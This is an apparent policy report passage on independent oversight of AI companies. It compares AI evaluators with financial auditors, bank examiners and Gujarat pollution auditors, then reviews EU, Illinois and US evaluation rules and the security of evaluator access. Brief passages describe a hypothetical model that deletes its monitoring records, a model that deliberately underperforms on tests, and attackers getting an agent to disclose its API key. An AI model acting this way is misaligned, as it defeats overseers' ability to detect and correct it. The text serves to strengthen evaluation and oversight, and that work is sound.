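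These figures probably overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. The board chose 48 for their risk, 12 at random and 4 for a special team studying particular topics. All eight deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk. The lack of deficiencies in the random sample is encouraging, but the sample is small. If a fifth of KPMG's audits were deficient, 12 random ones would still include none about 7% of the time.

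Accounts can be correct even when the audit is deficient, and none of KPMG's eight deficient audits led to a corrected opinion. But the PCAOB often cannot tell whether the accounts were correct, because its inspectors have only the auditor's records and the company's public statements. They can see that an auditor skipped a test, but are less likely to notice if the company gave the auditor false records.

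### Doubts about the inspectors

The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in a single year. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, questions the drop in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17%. Kramer calculates that the odds of such a large fall happening by chance were 1 in 14,000.

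Kramer suspects that the inspectors' superiors have become more lenient. The SEC, which oversees the board, has replaced all but one of the board's members since President Trump returned to office, and has cut the board's budget. Each audit firm sees a draft of the inspection report on it and has 30 days to challenge the draft. In 2025 the board dated all four reports on the same day, but in 2026 it dated them across nine weeks, with EY's last. Kramer thinks successful challenges might explain the different dates. The board's new chair used to work at EY, and Kramer could not establish whether he had stayed out of decisions about the firm.

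The firms say their audits got better. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the industry's Center for Audit Quality, calls the results "meaningful progress". BDO and Grant Thornton also improved considerably, though inspectors still faulted a third of their audits. The board might also have picked easier audits to inspect. Kramer's odds rule out luck, but they don't show whether the cause was better audits, easier ones or more lenient inspectors.

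Kramer admits that his account is speculative. It is also hard to test, because the law requires the board to keep draft reports and firms' challenges confidential. METR could show that Anthropic's public wording understated its private estimate because METR had both versions. Nobody outside the process can make the same comparison for the board's reports. However, a company's audit committee can ask its auditor for the draft findings, and Congress could probably demand them.

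The board has proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

### Examiners who work inside banks

Bank examiners work for public authorities such as the Federal Reserve. They can demand a bank's records and question its officers under oath, and the authority can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work on site for long periods.

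Bank examiners' findings are confidential because news of a weakness could make depositors rush to withdraw their money. This is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing when an examiner has been too lenient. This kind of leniency is usually called regulatory capture, where regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to control.

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked Columbia University finance professor David Beim to find out why the New York Fed had failed to see the crisis coming. Beim had unlimited access on condition that the results stayed secret, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2014). He interviewed dozens of employees and delivered a 27-page report in 2009.

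Beim found that the main obstacle was the New York Fed's own culture. According to Common Dreams (2014), examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, and managers weakened findings through consensus and repeated vetting. Gatekeepers used their authority to protect the banks they supervised. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in" (CU Times, 2014).

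New York Fed officials asked Beim to remove the phrase "regulatory capture", according to ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014). (ICBA represents small banks, which have long complained that regulators favour large ones.) The supervisor's remark still appeared in a footnote. Beim was in much the same position as an invited AI evaluator, since the institution he was judging had chosen him, given him access and then tried to edit his most damaging line.

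### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Two years later the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra says her superiors pressed her to change this finding and that the New York Fed fired her in 2012 when she refused. She had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released some of the recordings in September 2014.

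Segarra claimed that the New York Fed had not followed Beim's recommendations itself and had fired her for following them, CU Times reports. The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had fired her only for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without a trial, so it never decided which account was right.

That November, Dudley defended the New York Fed before a Senate subcommittee, to which he submitted *Testimony on improving financial institution supervision* (2014). Under questioning, he compared a bank supervisor to a fire warden who makes sure a building is safe, rather than a police officer on patrol. The comparison has some merit, because examiners need bankers to tell them about problems early, and bankers may say less to someone who treats them as suspects. But examiners are not much use if they are reluctant to contradict the bankers.

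Beim's report is better evidence of deference than Segarra's recordings. The recordings cover a few months at one bank and come from someone in a legal dispute with her former employer. Beim spoke to dozens of people, and the institution he criticised had commissioned his report.

It is less clear that working inside the banks caused the examiners' deference. The managers who weakened findings mostly worked at the New York Fed, so moving the examiners out of the banks would not have stopped them. Still, sharing a building with bankers for years might change someone's sympathies, and *Regulatory Capture of the New York Fed*, by the think tank Demos, lists the examiners' location as a concern.

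The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* objects instead that Beim treated capture as a management problem when its causes lie deeper. The Foundation expects capture to grow as regulators gain power, and wants to take bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve. Capture probably does have deeper causes, but management can still affect it, because an examiner who fears for her job when she reports a problem will report fewer problems.

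### Amodei's comparison

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The daily work is similar, since both groups see internal records, talk to staff and stay long enough to learn how the organization runs. Both may also come to like the people they are judging.

It is much weaker on power, as the table shows. The right-hand column describes METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026.

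| | Examiners at a large bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the evaluator comes in? | A public authority | Anthropic |
| Can the company refuse a request for records? | Not lawfully | Yes |
| Can the company send the evaluator away? | No | Yes |
| Who can order the company to fix a problem? | The authority | Nobody on METR's side |
| What does the public see? | Almost nothing | METR's conclusions, with Anthropic's redactions |

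*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent, but no law requires Anthropic to maintain it. Amodei called on governments to require other leading AI companies to grant similar access. Such a law would make the comparison more accurate, particularly if it also covered Anthropic and did not let the company choose its evaluator.

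The New York Fed's examiners deferred to banks even though they could not lose their access. METR faces similar social pressure, and it can also lose its access. But METR publishes its reviews, a protection the examiners lacked. Outsiders can read a year of these reviews and look for signs of leniency. Nobody outside the New York Fed could do this with its examiners' findings, and Beim needed special permission.

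### How pollution audits worked in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and waste water.

The system had good safeguards on paper. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, which is stricter than the American rule on rotating audit partners. Each team could audit only 15 factories a year, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

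Audit prices were so low that many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time), but factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the industry said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. The sample was all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 factories under the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

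1. The research team assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again at a random 20% of the sites, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which sites the colleges would visit.
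4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of factories under the old rules. The team could then compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

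### What the new rules changed

Audit reports under the old system were largely unreliable. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors tended to report readings just under the limit, which attract less attention than suspiciously low ones. Of their readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements.

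The second row of the table covers all pollutants, and its last figure comes from the team's estimate of how much the new rules narrowed the gap. The two rows below it cover only dust and soot.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of factories | 240 | 233 |
| Excess of readings reported as legal over readings that were | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Dust readings reported just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
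| Dust readings actually just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

So the new rules removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but some auditors still preferred a figure just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules, 9 of them in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules than at the others. The same firms therefore behaved differently depending on who had chosen them, who paid them and whether anyone might check their work, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

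About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

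The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues explain that honest reports changed factories' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

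The team tentatively estimates that the new rules cost $1,300 per factory and bring $7,300 in benefits, although these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### Why nobody can say which change worked

The experiment introduced the first three changes together at the same factories, so comparing the two groups measures only the combined effect of the changes. Separating their effects would have required some factories with random assignment alone, others with central pay alone, and so on. With 473 factories, each group would have been too small for a clear result.

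Some of the changes might also achieve little on their own. An auditor who gets higher pay but faces no checks can keep the money and invent the readings as before. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, which works against the repeat measurements. Random assignment at the old price would leave honest auditors working at a loss. If the effect of each change depends on which others are in place, there is no single way to divide the 80% among them.

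Reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This suggests that the bonus helped. But the team also reassigned auditors at the start of each year, and every factory under the new rules got the bonus at the same time, so there was no comparison group for the bonus alone. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a surprise repeat measurement at one of their factories, which is tentative evidence that checking helps.

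A government that copied only the cheapest part of the package might not get the same result. The four parts also do not transfer equally well to AI evaluation. Any authority with money can assign evaluators at random and pay them from a pool, although Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, as an embedded AI evaluator also would. Repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses need something that a second person can measure independently, such as dust from a chimney or, if the second evaluator gets the same access, the results of many tests of an AI model. The soundness of a company's safety case mostly cannot be measured this way, so a second evaluator could disagree with the first without showing that either had been lenient.

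## What AI laws and government agreements give outside evaluators

Bank examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, and the European Union has come closest to giving a public authority similar power over AI companies. Since August 2026, its officials have been able to demand access to a company's models and appoint experts to test them, but as far as the public knew in late November, they had only asked questions. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits by a firm that the AI company chooses and pays. Britain and the US federal government rely on voluntary agreements with companies.

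| | EU evaluations | Illinois audits | UK and US government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand access? | The European Commission | The auditor, once hired | Nobody |
| Access to what? | Whatever the evaluation needs, including weights | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Whatever the company agrees to |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The Commission | The company | The institutes use their own staff |
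| Who pays? | Presumably the Commission | The company | Taxpayers |
| What does the public see? | No business secrets | A summary and a redacted report | Some UK results; the US institute has stopped publishing its research |

### The EU's power to evaluate models

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. *Article 92* of the Act lets the Office evaluate a model to check whether a company is obeying the Act, if earlier requests for information did not settle the question. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are dangers large enough to matter across the EU.

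The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can ask for source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state as it runs. It can also ask for "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can order this access, whereas OpenAI's pilot did not deliver the similar access Altman had promised.

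This power covers access to the model. The article on access does not mention staff interviews, internal messages or usage logs, so the Commission would probably have to seek those through its separate power to request information.

The Commission can tell the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This is meant to stop the company from learning the test questions, though evaluators working on the company's computers may struggle to confirm that the logging is off.

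The Commission usually picks outside experts from people who answer a public call. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the past 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with AI companies. The rule therefore counts against the evaluators with the most experience of this work, though it does not automatically exclude them. The company can object to an expert, and the Commission may dismiss the expert if the company clearly proves a lack of independence or competence.

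A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the market while it investigates. The unit that would carry out the evaluations had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

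The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Its signatories, including Stuart Russell, object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

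To check compliance, the Commission has to ask questions before it can go further, so three months of questions do not prove that it is reluctant to do so. It does not have to ask first when it is investigating a systemic risk, and the attack on Hugging Face seems a good reason to open such an investigation.

### Three levels of "appropriate" access

Companies can meet their duties under the AI Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories promise independent outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their most capable models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that access can be appropriate if it follows "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", but that the Code does not specify what any of these involves. The Code is clearer about time, asking for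 at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In 2025, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, one for each phrase in the Code. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | An evaluation it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, raw chain of thought, checkpoints, and a version without safety training | Basic facts about training data, tests and safeguards | Finding out whether the public model cannot help make a nerve agent or merely refuses to |
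| AL2 | The probability of each word the model might write, and fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's own data | How the company ran its own tests | Measuring a dangerous behaviour too rare to show up in ordinary testing |
| AL3 | Activations, and full control over fine-tuning | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | Looking inside the model for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test |

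The AL1 evaluation works because a model without safety training will try to answer. If its instructions for making a nerve agent are useless, the public model probably lacks the knowledge too. If they are good, only the safeguards prevent the public model from giving them to users.

Suppose a certain prompt leads a model to start deleting its monitoring records once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read the outputs would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, since 0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is about 5%. A model that gets the same prompt a million times a day would do it 100 times a day. With AL2 access to the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of a particular command directly. This works best if the evaluator knows which command to look for, and less well if the model reasons at length first, because the chance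 then depends on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

At AL3, an evaluator can train a simple detector on the model's activations in cases where the model is known to be holding back, then run it during a real test. Researchers have used this kind of access to models with public weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried it with a closed model. OpenAI has since given Goodfire access to model internals, though mainly to help its own researchers.

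Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the least that the Code allows and think companies could already offer AL2. Their scheme gives evaluators and companies defined levels of access to negotiate over, but people already use its labels differently. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) adopt the three levels but move the raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2. A company that promised "AL1 access" could therefore withhold the raw chain of thought and cite the RUSI report. The levels also leave out usage logs and staff interviews, because Charnock and colleagues designed them for tests of what a model can do.

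### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York have similar AI laws but do not require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these companies to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own published safety framework, issued the required reports on new models and avoided misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because this is a compliance audit, the auditor does not have to test any models. A company that writes an undemanding framework will also pass more easily.

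The access provisions are stronger. The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. Auditors will therefore be able to compare the public and private versions of a report, as METR did at Anthropic, but without depending on the company's goodwill.

The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the Act lets the company keep its redactions even when officials ask to see the report. Only the auditor and the company are therefore sure to see the whole report. Brundage and colleagues wanted regulators to get the full version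 in some cases.

The fine for skipping an audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company the rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

### Agreements with government institutes

Hurel and colleagues report that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US institute, which began as the AI Safety Institute, also tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Both have sometimes had unusually good access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic let both institutes attack several versions of their safeguards and told them about the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. But neither institute can require such access, and UK AISI could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

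A government institute does not need the company's money, but it needs to be independent of politicians. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the US institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the institute also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing if the White House influenced a finding.

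In August the White House finalised its own voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not judge what companies had agreed to.

The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The December deadline is for hiring the auditors and gives little indication of when they will finish an audit or what they will see.

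Two federal proposals would go further. The White House has considered giving the Accord legal force, and Amodei wants a law that requires other leading companies to let in embedded evaluators. A federal law could also replace the Illinois audit, because the state will let companies follow federal rules instead if it finds those rules at least equivalent.

### The case for restricting access

A company cannot recall stolen weights. Whoever has them can remove the safeguards with further training, and the company cannot ban that user or fix the stolen copy. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. LLaMA was not very dangerous, but a current model that can break into corporate networks would be.

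Trade secrets are harder to protect because evaluators remember what they learn, and METR and Apollo Research work with several competing companies. Even an honest evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models could reveal to a rival which method works by asking an unusually well-informed question. If such leaks speed up every company's research, they also leave less time for safety work.

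Evaluators also need some of what criminals want most, such as a version of the model that never refuses and a list of known ways around its safeguards, and a single dishonest employee could misuse them.

Users' privacy is a separate concern, since removing names from conversations does not always hide who wrote them. This is a strong reason to restrict access to usage logs and some incident records, but it barely applies to weights or safety reports.

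Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies, to rate the security risks of each kind of access. Google funded the project. Ratings range from low, where the access contributes little to an attack, to high, where the attack would be much harder without it. The table shows some of these ratings.

| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
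|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest form of access overall, but they warn that their ratings are indicative and that some of the threats are hypothetical.

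The matrix's ratings do not measure how much risk additional evaluators add, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to admit, for example, six of them. The matrix rates sending queries high for bypassing safeguards, but every paying customer can already send queries, so admitting one more evaluator to a public model adds very little risk. Thousands of employees may already be able to see some of the other material.

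### Attacks on METR

Attackers have already targeted evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, a METR researcher without access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in an AI-written app disabled the login check, and attackers got an agent to reveal the key it used to access public models. They used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal tests also use enormous amounts of credits and partly because the credits were free and had no spending limit.

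In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, began probing METR's public systems. During the same period, METR had accidentally put some output from sensitive models in a database that a bug in its public website could expose. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR believes they never discovered the bug or saw any private data.

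METR had a security certification and outside consultants when this happened. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems. The first incident suggests that limiting each researcher's access works, since the thieves got only a key to public models. The second shows that private data can end up in the wrong place even at an organisation that takes security seriously. Both incidents are good reasons to leave the most sensitive data at the company and let evaluators work on it there.

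### How to give access more safely

The simplest method is a secure room. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts and staff screening. Illinois will let companies restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to read documents on the premises. Such restrictions make a leak less likely but slow the work, as the Study 329 team found with GSK's remote desktop. An auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare long documents or defend a disputed finding.

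Remote queries are better suited to testing models. The evaluator sends instructions to the company's servers, which can fine-tune the model or return its activations without releasing the weights. This addresses much of the concern about theft, because very few evaluations need a copy of the weights. It protects trade secrets less well, because researchers have worked out some of a model's design from the probabilities it returns. The company may therefore need to limit how many queries an evaluator can send.

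The company can watch every query, which is a drawback for the evaluator. Some newer tools protect both sides. A secure enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer, can run the evaluator's test on the company's model without showing either party the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the inputs. A company could use one to prove that a published score came from the model it actually sells. This would have been useful when Meta entered a customised Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena. Charnock and colleagues think these tools need to become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them at scale.

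Someone other than the company could also vet the evaluators, which would avoid the doubts about OpenAI's power to reject members of Transluce's team. In the EU, the Commission checks an expert's security arrangements, much as a regulator vets researchers who request social media data under Article 40. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to pass a security assessment before they get access, and their credentials to expire automatically afterwards. An independent body could do that assessment once for all companies, which would also save small evaluators from repeating it for each one.

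These methods make it safer for evaluators to see the evidence, but they do not determine what evaluators may publish. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, and it could still have done so if METR had reviewed the evidence in a secure room.

### Which rules for auditors have become law

Brundage and colleagues proposed rules for the auditors as well as the companies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between companies and audit firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, with standards approved by the government, could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

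| Proposed rule | Illinois audits | EU evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose conflicts of interest | Yes, in the audit report | Yes, in a declaration of interest |
| Cooling-off period before an audit | No | Partly: the Commission considers contracts from at least the past 12 months |
| Cooling-off period after an audit | No | None in the rules on experts |
| Stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor | No | Yes, because the Commission chooses |
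| Make auditors less dependent on the company for money | Partly: the fee cannot depend on the result | Presumably, because the Commission appoints them |
| A separate body to oversee auditors | No | No, but the Commission can dismiss an expert |

In Illinois, someone could audit Anthropic days after leaving a job there, as long as the report disclosed the conflict. The EU is stricter about evaluators' past ties to a company but seems to have no rule about the jobs they take afterwards. Yet if outside advisers to a company under investigation have seen confidential files, they must tell the Commission about any job they take with that company or a competitor in the next three years.

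Illinois also forbids the company and its auditor from having a "financial interest" in each other. This clearly covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers a partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture. The audit provision does not stop an auditor from selling the company other services, a practice Congress restricted for financial auditors after Enron.

The yearly audit schedule is another weakness. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. An Illinois company could publish a favourable report, release a very different model the next month, and not be due for a new audit for most of a year.

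The most serious gap is that companies choose and pay their auditors. The Gujarat experiment replaced that arrangement with good results, and Illinois could do the same fairly easily. Levi and colleagues note that the state can already charge large AI developers fees to cover the cost of administering the Act. With an amendment, the state could assign auditors itself and pay them from those fees.
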